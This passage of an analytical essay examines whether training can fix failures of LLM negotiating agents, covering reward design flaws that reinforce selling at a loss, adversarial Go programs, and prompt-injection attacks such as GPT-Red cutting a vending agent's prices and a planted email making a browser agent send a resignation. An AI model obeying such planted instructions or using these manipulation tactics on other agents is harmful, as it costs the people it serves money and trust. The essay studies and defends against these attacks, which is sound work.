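Liu and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers, but the trained buyer's result is higher than both. The results for every seller except the first also contain an inconsistency, because the trained buyer's reported reward almost equals its average share of the surplus per deal, which is impossible if the many talks without a deal count as zero. Perhaps one of the averages covers a different set of talks. If the rewards cover only completed deals, multiplying them by the share of talks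 that ended in a deal gives 0.31 for the trained buyer against the GPT-5.4 seller and 0.17 for GPT-5.4 as buyer, so the trained buyer would still lead.

The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers were more familiar to the buyer than they sound. Each was the seller from training with a short paragraph added to its instructions, telling it to plead, to threaten and insult, or to refuse almost every offer. Liu and colleagues call these sellers adversarial, but nobody had selected their messages for their effect on this particular buyer, and their instructions did not suggest posing as an official or planting false orders. The results show that the buyer withstood emotional pressure and hard bargaining.

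GPT-5.4 as the seller was a better test of unfamiliarity. The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half against it, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by slightly more than half, so the seller may just have been tougher. That is a weaker explanation for the missed deals, because GPT-5.4 closed about 91% of deals as a buyer with either seller, while the trained buyer's share dropped from 92% to 75%. The trained buyer had apparently learned how low it could bid before one particular seller refused, and then bid too low for GPT-5.4.

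### A seller with several buyers

In July, the same group trained a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The seller had one item and three possible buyers, each in a separate chat. It could send at most seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. One buyer had a low limit, one a medium limit, and one could afford the full list price. The software set every opening bid at 25% to 30% of the list price, so that the seller could not immediately tell who would pay most.

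The seller's reward was its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its limit, capped at 1. For a chair listed at $80 with a limit of $40, a sale at $60 scores 20/40, or 0.5. Offering or accepting less than the limit scored −1. The seller first learned to avoid this penalty, and the share of talks in which it went below its limit fell from about 25% to 0.5% within 12 updates. It then learned to close more deals, but it did not learn to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price until after about 30 updates.

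To test the seller in a different market, the researchers made four changes at once:

- Buyers' limits could fall anywhere from 40% to 115% of the list price, instead of in three separate ranges.
- Buyers chose their own opening bids.
- Each buyer was one of three versions of the buying agent, drawn at random, instead of always the same version.
- There were five buyers instead of three, and the seller could send nine messages instead of seven.

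| | Before training | After training | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, original market | −0.151 | 0.580 | 0.123 |
| Reward, changed market | 0.059 | 0.540 | 0.400 |
| Deals closed, original market | 35.5% | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| Deals closed, changed market | 73.7% | 70.7% | 95.1% |
| Deals made with the richest buyer, original market | 57.1% | 99.5% | 38.2% |
| Deals made with the richest buyer, changed market | 56.4% | 70.7% | 46.5% |
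| Talks with a price below the limit, original market | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Talks with a price below the limit, changed market | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trained seller still respected its limit in the changed market and earned more than any other model. Its average profit per deal rose from 70% to 77% of the difference between its limit and the list price, but it closed slightly fewer deals than it had before training. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, closed 96% of its talks in that market without going below its limit. A deal was therefore probably possible in nearly all of the talks, but the trained seller missed about a quarter of them.

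The trained seller's lead over GPT-5.1 also shrank, from 0.457 to 0.140. Liu and colleagues attribute this to buyers setting their own opening bids, which revealed more about their limits and helped the untrained models. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid 63.7% of the time, so choosing the highest opening bidder would have worked nearly as well as the trained seller, which found the richest buyer 70.7% of the time. The trained seller contacted an average of 2.39 of the five buyers, about as many as when there were only three, although Liu and colleagues write that it actively checks the whole market.

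The buyers in this test were largely familiar to the seller. All three versions were checkpoints, copies of the April experiment's buyer saved after 50, 60 and 70 updates in a single training run. The seller had trained against the copy from update 60, so a third of the test buyers were exact copies of its practice partner. With five buyers drawn at random for each market, the chance that none was such a copy is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so about 87% of the test markets contained at least one.

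The other two copies differed from the practice partner by ten updates and had learned from the same starting model against the same kind of seller, so they probably bargained in much the same way. The test is therefore decent evidence that the seller can cope with a different market, but weak evidence that it can cope with different counterparts. Because all four changes were made at once, nobody can tell which of them made the seller lose deals.

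### Better prices or more deals

Both of these agents had a reward that punished losing deals. Bergemann and colleagues trained their models without such a reward, and the results were much less encouraging. They tested the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models before training, after imitation, and again after reinforcement learning. The test counterparts were GPT-4.1, which was also the practice partner in reinforcement learning, and o3-mini, which was not used in either training stage. The imitation stage copied DeepSeek-R1, so both counterparts were still new to the models when it ended. Each condition covered 400 listings with a zone of possible agreement and 400 without one.

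| Measure | Counterpart | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share per deal, 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Surplus share per deal, 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Possible deals closed, 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Possible deals closed, 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
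| Losing sales without a zone, 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Losing sales without a zone, 8B seller | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most conditions, against counterparts they had not encountered before. It helped most with cheap goods, where the range of prices acceptable to both sides is narrow and easy to miss. In the cheapest fifth of the listings, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The models had apparently learned to scale their offers to the item's value, not just to memorize prices.

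But imitation also made most of the models too selective. After imitation, sellers took between 51% and 68% of the surplus per deal, depending on the price of the goods, but the 14B seller closed fewer than half of the deals available to it. Even at 68% per deal, closing half the deals would give it only about 34% of the available surplus, less than the 38% it won before any training. The exception was the weak 8B buyer, which closed more deals and better ones after imitation, probably because it had barely been able to negotiate before.

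Reinforcement learning then restored the 14B seller's deals but removed most of the price gains. On most measures, the two stages together left the models within two percentage points of where they had started. The 8B seller also went back to selling at a loss. Against the unfamiliar o3-mini, it did so in 26 of 400 talks, up from 16 before training. The 14B seller did so in at most one of 400 at every stage.

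### When a losing deal scores the same as leaving

Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to the reward, which added four parts:

*R* = 0.5 × (valid commands) + 0.5 × (commands that run) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + (surplus share)

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The third part penalizes behavior such as accepting worse terms than the agent has already refused, but it does not account for the agent's price limit. The surplus share counts as zero if there is no deal or a losing one.

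Suppose the seller's limit for the chair is $40 and the buyer's is $38, so no price suits both. In eight attempts at this negotiation, the seller's agent sells at $37 four times and leaves four times. If its commands and offers are otherwise flawless, every attempt scores 1.5. Training compares each attempt's score with the average of the eight, so the agent learns nothing from selling at a loss. When some price does suit both, closing a deal can earn up to one more point, while leaving earns nothing extra. Training therefore often reinforces closing deals without discouraging the agent from closing at a loss.

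A bonus for closing deals can make this worse. Suppose a developer who wants more deals sets the bonus at 0.2. The four losing sales now score 1.7 and the four sensible exits still score 1.5. The average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each losing sale has an advantage of +1 and each exit has an advantage of −1. Training now makes selling at $37 more likely. A sale at $20 would get the same score, because the reward ignores the size of the loss. A smaller bonus would not help much, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. With a bonus of 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are still about +1 and −1.

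The explanation fits the 14B seller, which accepted lower prices, closed many more deals and earned more reward overall, but it doesn't fit the 8B buyer as well. After imitation, the buyer closed about 70% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1, the counterpart it later practised on, and took 40.8% of the surplus in each, for an average surplus score of about 0.28. After reinforcement learning, it took only 20.4% per deal, so its score could not have exceeded about 0.20 even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the surplus score, one of the parts of the reward it should have raised. The other three parts may have contributed, since together they are worth up to 1.5 points and the surplus share is worth at most 1, but nobody has tested this.

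Bergemann and colleagues propose three fixes but test none of them. The first is a penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit. With a one-point penalty, a losing sale in the example would score 0.5 and leaving would score 1.5, so training would push the agent towards leaving. The second is to practise against many different opponents. The third is to train in stages, first rewarding the agent for keeping to its limit and only later for getting a good price.

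The two agents that Liu and colleagues trained come closest to a test of the penalty, and both nearly stopped breaking their limits. But these experiments also used a larger model, different counterparts and no imitation stage, so the penalty may not be the only cause. A proper test would train the same 8B seller with and without the penalty and change nothing else. Liu and colleagues' seller also learned to respect its limit first and raise its price later without any staged reward, so a strong penalty may make the third repair, separate stages, unnecessary.

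### What happened to Go programs

None of this shows how a trained negotiator would fare against someone who looks for its weaknesses. The best-studied comparison comes from the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays better than any human, mostly because it has practised against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring.

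In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which such an attack was under way. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary a little further against the defended version, and the adversary began winning again.

The defence still made the renewed attack use more computing power for each gain in win rate than an attack on an undefended version did. The researchers therefore thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, beating KataGo could take too much computing power to be practical.

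Over the following year, Go players found other versions of the ring attack online, and the developers added these positions too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. New adversaries beat both, although each had received more than twice as much of this defensive training as a version that the earlier researchers had tested.

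One of these adversaries won 91% of its games against the 2023 network without using a ring. It repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones, a mistake that the defensive positions did not cover. This attack worked less well when KataGo had more time to search ahead, so the new weakness was in some ways milder than the old one. But once the attacks had been found, human experts could reproduce them without a computer.

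A test against the original adversary would have made the defence look successful. This matters for negotiators because the main test of the rules that Wang and colleagues distilled from attacks had the same weakness.

A Go program cannot leave a bad game, but a negotiator can avoid every losing deal by always refusing prices beyond its limit, however cleverly the other side plays. The negotiator is exposed to more kinds of attack, though, because a seller can write anything, while a Go opponent can only place stones.

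### The trained buyer meets a seller trained against it

Liu and colleagues' July experiment can serve as an attack on their April buyer, though they never describe it that way. The seller trained against a single frozen copy of that buyer, and its reward was the profit it made. Every buyer in the original market was this same copy, so the tests differed only in the seller.

GPT-5.1 made an average profit per deal of 18% of the difference between its limit and the list price. The seller that had trained against this buyer, which had bargained so well in April, made 70%. For the chair listed at $80, with a seller's limit of $40, the buyer would pay about $47 to GPT-5.1 and about $68 to the trained seller.

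Part of this gain came from choosing customers. The trained seller made almost all its deals with the buyer who could pay most, while GPT-5.1 made only 38% of its deals with that buyer. The market also restricted the buyers by fixing their opening bids and letting each receive at most three messages from the seller. In Liu and colleagues' sample transcript, though, the seller simply kept repeating its list price of $34.99, and the buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50. The seller claimed it couldn't go below the list price, but its real limit was $18.75. This reversed the April example, in which a seller believed the buyer's bluff about its highest price.

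The buyer's limit in that negotiation was $38.37, so it still gained almost $6. The software rejected any bid above a buyer's limit, so the experiment could not show whether a seller that practiced against this buyer would eventually get it to agree to a loss. It showed that a buyer can do well against GPT-5.4 and several rude sellers and still give up a lot of money to an opponent that has trained against it.

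### Fewer broken limits, more missed deals

Of these failures, training has come closest to eliminating offers beyond a clearly stated limit. The trained seller made none in 256 negotiations in its original market, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The trained buyer made about one in 512 with the begging and insulting sellers and six in 512 with the unyielding one, so pressure still had a small effect.

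Further training made poor prices less common but did not eliminate them. The trained buyer and seller both got better terms than the untrained model in every test, including those with unfamiliar sellers or a changed market. The size of the improvement depended on the counterpart, and the buyer's advantage shrank sharply against a seller that had been trained against it.

Training mostly changed where missed deals occurred. The trained buyer missed few deals with its practice partner but many with GPT-5.4. After imitation training, the 14B Qwen3 seller went from closing almost every deal to missing half of them. Reinforcement learning fixed that, but it led to lower prices and, in the smaller model, more sales at a loss. The freight policy trained against rivals similarly found a match in almost any market but overpaid as a shipper.

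These experiments did not test for several failures. Each agent knew which item to trade and had its limit as a single number, so it had no chance to misread what its principal wanted or to make a promise about a pickup. No counterpart was told to plant instructions in a listing or pretend to be an official. The talks ended after a handful of messages, too few to produce the drift that shopkeeping agents showed over weeks. The practice partners stayed fixed, so the experiments could not show whether two agents that keep learning from each other would ever settle into stable strategies.

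## The argument that training cannot eliminate these failures

Better training has made some failures rare, but it has moved others around more than it has removed them. Whether more training could remove them all is a separate question, and there is a general argument that it could not:

1. Training covers finitely many counterparts and conditions.
2. After release, counterparts adapt, and they profit from finding cases the training missed.
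3. No single policy does best against every mix of counterparts.
4. A language model receives evidence, offers and instructions as the same kind of text.
5. So some failures remain.

The first four claims are largely true, but they support the fifth much better for some failures than for others.

### Learning a rule from finitely many cases

No developer can let an agent practise against everyone it will meet, but a limited set of cases can teach it a rule that works with all of them, as a child who has done a few hundred sums can add numbers she has never seen. "Never sell below $40" is such a rule, because it gives the right answer whatever the buyer writes. The seller that Liu and colleagues trained seems to have learned something close to it, since it kept to its limit in both the original market and a changed one.

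Generalisation also helps attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to find prompt injections. The model successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios, which differed from those GPT-Red was trained on. Human testers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios.

The first premise is true, but it shows only that an agent will meet untested situations, which the agent may still handle well. To generalise, though, an agent needs a rule to learn, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, the right response to a seller's "final offer" depends on how many sellers are bluffing that month, which the agent can't tell from its training data or the message.

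Testing also can't confirm that an agent has learned a rule without exceptions. If an agent makes no losing deals in *n* independent tests, its true rate of losing deals could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to counterparts like those in the tests.

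### Counterparts with a reason to search

An untested weakness matters more if somebody is looking for it. Wang and colleagues also ran their profit-driven search on a sealed-bid auction in which two bidders each valued the item at 30. One attacker sent its rival a fake notice from the test's supervisor that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. In the most extreme games, attackers won the item for 5 or less. Other research has repeatedly found that defences that stop a fixed list of attacks fail once attackers can adapt to them.

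GPT-Red also attacked a working business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. OpenAI first gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, where it could see which tools the agent used. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. It also got the agent to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and it cancelled another customer's order.

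Developers can search for weaknesses too, and they have some advantages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to help protect the agent in its web browser. The attacker tries each injection in a simulator and reads the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one case, it planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the e-mail and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen the agent's defences.

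Most counterparts also have little to gain. Somebody selling one chair will not build a simulator to earn another $8. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first for language models. The small number of incidents could mean that attackers have found little worth taking, or that victims don't notice, as a buyer wouldn't if her agent paid $59 when it could have paid $52.

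The second premise therefore holds where a counterpart deals with the same agent often or for large sums, as a supplier to a big retailer does. Someone will then probably find a weakness if there is one, but the premise doesn't show that there will always be another.

### Buyers who all claim a limit of $50

The third premise doesn't depend on attackers or on the quality of training. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a chair, and every buyer claims a limit of $50. Most are telling the truth, but a share *q* could pay $80, and the seller's agent can't tell the two groups apart.

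If the agent trusts the claim and sells at $50, it earns $10 every time. If it holds at $70, the honest buyers leave and the bluffers pay, so it earns $30 from each bluffer, or 30*q* dollars per buyer on average, where *q* is the share of buyers who bluff. Trusting the claim earns more when *q* is below one third.

The agent could also hedge by choosing at random. If it trusts one buyer in three and holds firm with the others, it earns 10/3 + 20*q* on average.

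| Share of buyers who are bluffing | Sell at $50 | Hold at $70 | Trust one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $3.33 |
| 20% | $10.00 | $6.00 | $7.33 |
| 33.3% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 50% | $10.00 | $15.00 | $13.33 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $30.00 | $23.33 |

This hedge earns at most $6.67 less than the better of the two fixed policies, and no other hedge has a smaller worst-case shortfall. But one of the fixed policies always beats it unless all three columns are equal.

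Now suppose that 20% of buyers were bluffing when the developer trained the agent, so it correctly learned to trust buyers who claim a limit of $50. A bluffer who pays $50 instead of $70 saves $20. As word spreads, more people who could pay $80 come and claim a limit of $50, until they make up half of all buyers. The agent still earns $10 per buyer, but it would now average $15 by holding firm at $70. If the developer retrains it to hold firm, the agent loses every honest buyer. The bluffers also no longer have a reason to come, and once they are back to 20% of buyers, the new policy averages $6 per buyer, compared with $10 under the old one.

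None of these sales is a losing deal, since even the trusting agent gets $10 more than its floor. Selling for $50 to someone who could pay $80 is a poor deal but not a failure in the sense used here. The failures come from holding firm, because every honest buyer who leaves is a missed deal. The agent could avoid all failures by selling to everyone at $50, but if half of the buyers are bluffing, it gives up a third of what it could earn.

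### An agent that keeps learning

A good reply is that a policy doesn't have to be this rigid. The agent could trust most buyers but hold firm with one in ten to see whether they still buy. While 20% are bluffing, each test costs an average of $4, or 40 cents when spread over all buyers. After 1,000 buyers the agent has run 100 tests, in which about 20 buyers paid $70. The standard error of the estimated share of bluffers is four percentage points, so the agent can be fairly confident that the true share is below a third. When more bluffers arrive, the agent will detect the increase and change its price.

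Theory supports this reply. Results dating to the statistician James Hannan's 1957 work show that a player can learn to do almost as well, on average over many rounds, as the best single choice in hindsight, whatever the other players do. In the chair example, the agent's average earnings would approach those of the better of the two fixed policies. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the agent can still do badly while learning. It also assumes that the other players' moves would have stayed the same, although buyers might have behaved differently if the agent had been firm from the start.

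One might hope for an agent that learns to predict its counterpart and then always responds in the best way. The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 why nobody can guarantee this when both sides learn. In his model, two players play the same game repeatedly, and payoffs in later rounds count for less. Each player starts with a belief about the strategies the other might use, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to it. Nachbar considered a set of strategies for each player and three requirements:

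- If both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to predict how play will continue.
- The sets are varied. If they contain a strategy, they also contain simple variations on it, for either player.
- Each player's own best response to its belief belongs to its set.

Nachbar proved that in many games no beliefs meet all three requirements. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose Ann's learning program, which doesn't randomise, is in her set. If the sets are varied enough, Ben's set contains a program that works out Ann's next move from the moves so far and plays whatever beats it. If Ann learned to predict this program and responded optimally, her move would beat Ben's. But his move always beats hers, so she can't do both.

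The theorem requires that neither player has a move that is always at least as good as every other. The players must also care little enough about the future, except in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where their patience makes no difference.

Because of these conditions, the theorem doesn't apply to a single sale between strangers, or to the chair example as it stands, where a buyer whose bluff fails can still pay $70 and so does at least as well by bluffing as by being honest. It becomes relevant when a failed bluff leaves the bluffer worse off than honesty would have and the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, as a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent might. Even then, two particular agents could learn to predict each other. Like Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about uncoupled learning, Nachbar's result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't imply failure in every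 case.

The third premise is the most secure of the four because it rests on arithmetic. An agent that keeps testing its counterparts can reduce the losses from a wrong policy, but each test risks driving away an honest buyer. The premise makes some mixture of poor prices and missed deals unavoidable, but it gives no reason to expect sales below $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already implies that even faultless bargainers miss some deals.

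### Instructions and evidence in one stream of text

For sales below $40, the fourth premise matters more. Two organisations made much the same point about it in December 2025.

The first was the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which put the user's input into a slot that the database never treats as a command.

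David C accepts that marking outside text as data and training the model to put its instructions first both make attacks harder. But the model itself does not enforce the distinction between instructions and data that these methods add, so he thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

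Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams aimed at people and expected attackers to keep adapting.

Both organisations have since given advice on living with the problem. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) noted that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It described a test in which an e-mail posing as routine business correspondence worked on ChatGPT half of the time. To catch such a message, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so. OpenAI therefore recommends designing systems to limit the damage from a successful attack. It also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, though not necessarily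 perfectly. In August, the NCSC called for isolation, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

These statements are credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in being more optimistic, but they are expert judgements, not proofs. The security researcher Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), writing that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader objected in the comments that the paper Schneier linked to doesn't prove this, and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection is reasonable because the premise describes how language models work today, and a future design could make it false.

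A shared stream of text doesn't make failure inevitable either. An office worker gets her manager's instructions and a fraudster's lies through the same inbox, and usually tells them apart. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best result so far for a model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent might meet, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of those situations.

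Even a zero success rate for attacks in one setting is little evidence that a model will resist them in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

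The fourth premise is therefore accurate for current models, and it explains why developers can't offer the guarantee that database programmers can. But it mainly concerns prompt injection. A model that perfectly separated its instructions from the seller's messages could still believe a bluff about a rival customer, because a bluff is false evidence rather than an instruction.

### Training against many opponents

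OpenAI has made the most ambitious attempt to prove the argument wrong. Training against one attacker can leave an agent vulnerable to the next, as happened with the Go programs. OpenAI instead trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks, which OpenAI then used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the GPT-Red training runs used as much computing power as some of its largest runs of this kind.

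An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", named after the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

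But the 0.05% comes from the attacker whose attacks the model had trained on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the company's figures for indirect attacks, which reach the agent through outside content such as web pages. These succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times the 0.05% rate. The figures for Terra and Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

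A test by the security firm Gray Swan reversed this order. Schneier reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, which had scored best on OpenAI's test.

OpenAI also acknowledges that as it scaled up this training, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models, although further training then reduced those threats. That is what one would expect if defenses are improving but new attacks can still be found. The experiments also tested resistance to planted instructions rather than bargaining, where a developer would still have to choose a mix of honest and bluffing opponents to use in training.

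### Whether one failure in 200 matters

Perhaps an agent that fails rarely enough doesn't need to be perfect. When Huang and colleagues used absurd arguments on GPT-5, it sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt to exploit the agent succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.005, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 139th attempt. A seller is unlikely to negotiate with the same buyer 139 times, but the buyer could approach 139 different sellers who all use the same agent.

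In practice, attempts are not independent. The table compares reported success rates for repeated prompt injections with the rates the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are from Schneier, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

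| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

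The formula overstates the danger in every row, though for Opus 5 rounding could account for much of the gap. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every negotiation carries the same small risk, or that attacks succeed 10% of the time in one negotiation out of 20 and never in the rest. In the second case, an attacker would succeed in at most 5% of randomly chosen negotiations, however many attempts he made in each.

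An attacker who learns from his attempts becomes more likely to succeed as he makes more of them, because he can reuse whatever worked before.

How much this matters depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the seller's agent earns $10 on an ordinary sale and makes a losing sale 0.5% of the time. It loses money on average only if each losing sale costs more than $1,990, because 0.995 × $10 = 0.005 × $1,990. A chair with a floor of $40 can't cost the seller more than $40, even if the agent gives it away, so a furniture shop could reasonably ignore the problem at this failure rate.

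If buyers find a tactic that works half the time and all use it, the agent comes out ahead only if a losing sale costs less than $10. Selling the chair for $20 loses the seller $20, so the agent would lose an average of $5 per negotiation. The shop's decision was sound only as long as the rate of losing sales stayed near 0.5%.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. He points out that parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and that no online database would be safe if they worked only 99% of the time. His argument is convincing for databases, where one successful attack can expose every customer's records, but less so for the sale of a chair, where one successful attack costs the price of the chair. A negotiating agent can resemble either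 case, depending on what it can sign, spend or reveal.

### No benefit, no zero, or no acceptable risk

People who say that training "can't fix" negotiating agents may mean that it doesn't help, that it can't reduce failures to zero, or that it can't make the risk acceptable.

Training can reduce these failures even if it can't eliminate them. The rules that Wang and colleagues added to prompts were not training in the strict sense, but OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 was, and it made successful attacks much rarer. That result is compatible with the argument that some failures will always remain, as is any improvement short of perfection.

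The argument supports the claim that training can't reduce these failures to zero, but more strongly for some failures than for others. The case is very strong for missed deals, because an agent that seeks good prices from people whose limits it can't see will sometimes lose an honest buyer. It is also strong for prompt injection in current language models, though there it rests on experience and on how the models work rather than on a proof. Unauthorised commitments are hard to eliminate partly because principals leave some instructions unsaid, and practice against more counterparts doesn't supply them.

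The argument is weakest for failures in which a model accepts a deal beyond a clearly stated limit. A policy of never selling below $40 exists, because a programmer could write it in one line. Since training is finite and attackers are persistent, it is doubtful, though not impossible, that a language model will learn this policy without exceptions. If a model did learn it, its developer could not confirm that from tests alone.

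The premises leave out how much a failure costs and how many attempts a counterpart gets, so they do not rule out training that makes the risk acceptable. A shop selling $40 chairs might accept a failure rate that would be reckless for an agent able to commit its principal to 24,000 Swiss francs. Because counterparts adapt, the shop would also have to keep measuring the rate after releasing its agent.

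## Limits set outside the model

If a shop never wants to sell below $40, a programmer can put that rule into the software that carries the model's offers to buyers, instead of relying on the model to learn it. The software will apply the rule whatever a buyer writes, so a system can be dependable in ways that its model is not.

Besides checking prices, the software can treat only offers in a fixed format as binding, end talks that run too long or repeat themselves, and ask the principal before committing to anything. The table shows how each measure works for the chair buyer with a $60 limit.

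| What goes wrong | Price limit in code | Fixed format for offers | Round cap and deadlock detection | Buyer's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes her urgency as permission to pay $66 | Blocks the deal | No effect | No effect | Stops it if she notices |
| Agent believes a false "final offer" of $59 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if she knows she could pay less |
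| Planted note raises her limit to $70 | Keeps the price to $60 or less | No effect | Leaves fewer turns for the attack | Stops it if she notices |
| Both agents keep repeating their prices | No effect | No effect | Ends the talks, may rescue the deal | No effect |
| Agent bids $66 for a chair offered at $58 | Blocks the bid | No effect | No effect | Stops it if she notices |
| Agent promises in chat to collect the chair tonight | No effect | Makes the promise non-binding if the seller knows the rules | No effect | Stops it only if the software recognises a promise |

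### A ceiling in code

The price rule rejects any bid or acceptance above $60. It blocks the $66 deal whatever caused it, because the code only compares two numbers and doesn't use the messages. But the rule only limits the money lost to misjudged intent, adversarial inputs and anomalous bids. An agent misled by the planted note may still pay $60, which leaves the buyer with no gain instead of a $6 loss.

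The rule doesn't prevent a firm from paying $59 for a chair when the seller would have taken $52. On a thousand chairs, the firm would overpay by $7,000. A ceiling of $52 would prevent this, but the firm would then miss every seller who needs at least $55.

The software also enforces a limit that is wrong. If the buyer types 600 instead of 60, it will let the agent pay $500 for the chair. If it checks only the price of each chair, it will allow a $58 chair with an $8 delivery fee, or two chairs at $45 each. When OpenAI's attacking model cut the price of an expensive vending machine item to $0.50, the system enforced its minimum price, but that minimum was far too low for the item.

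A limit is safest where the agent can't change it. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a trial by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which an AI agent ordered nine small pizzas. The agent's mandate from Lloyds Bank set a maximum per transaction and per month, and the agent never received the account's security details. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, instead pays with the customer's bank card, and a card number has no such limits built in.

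A developer can also keep the real $60 limit out of the model's instructions, so that no injection can extract it. But the model needs some limit to bargain with. If its instructions give $52, it will walk away from a seller who won't go below $55.

### Separating offers from talk

A price limit set outside the model depends on a fixed format that separates binding offers from other messages, as in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator. A program can compare $66 with $60, but it can't reliably interpret a message like "fine, let's do it your way".

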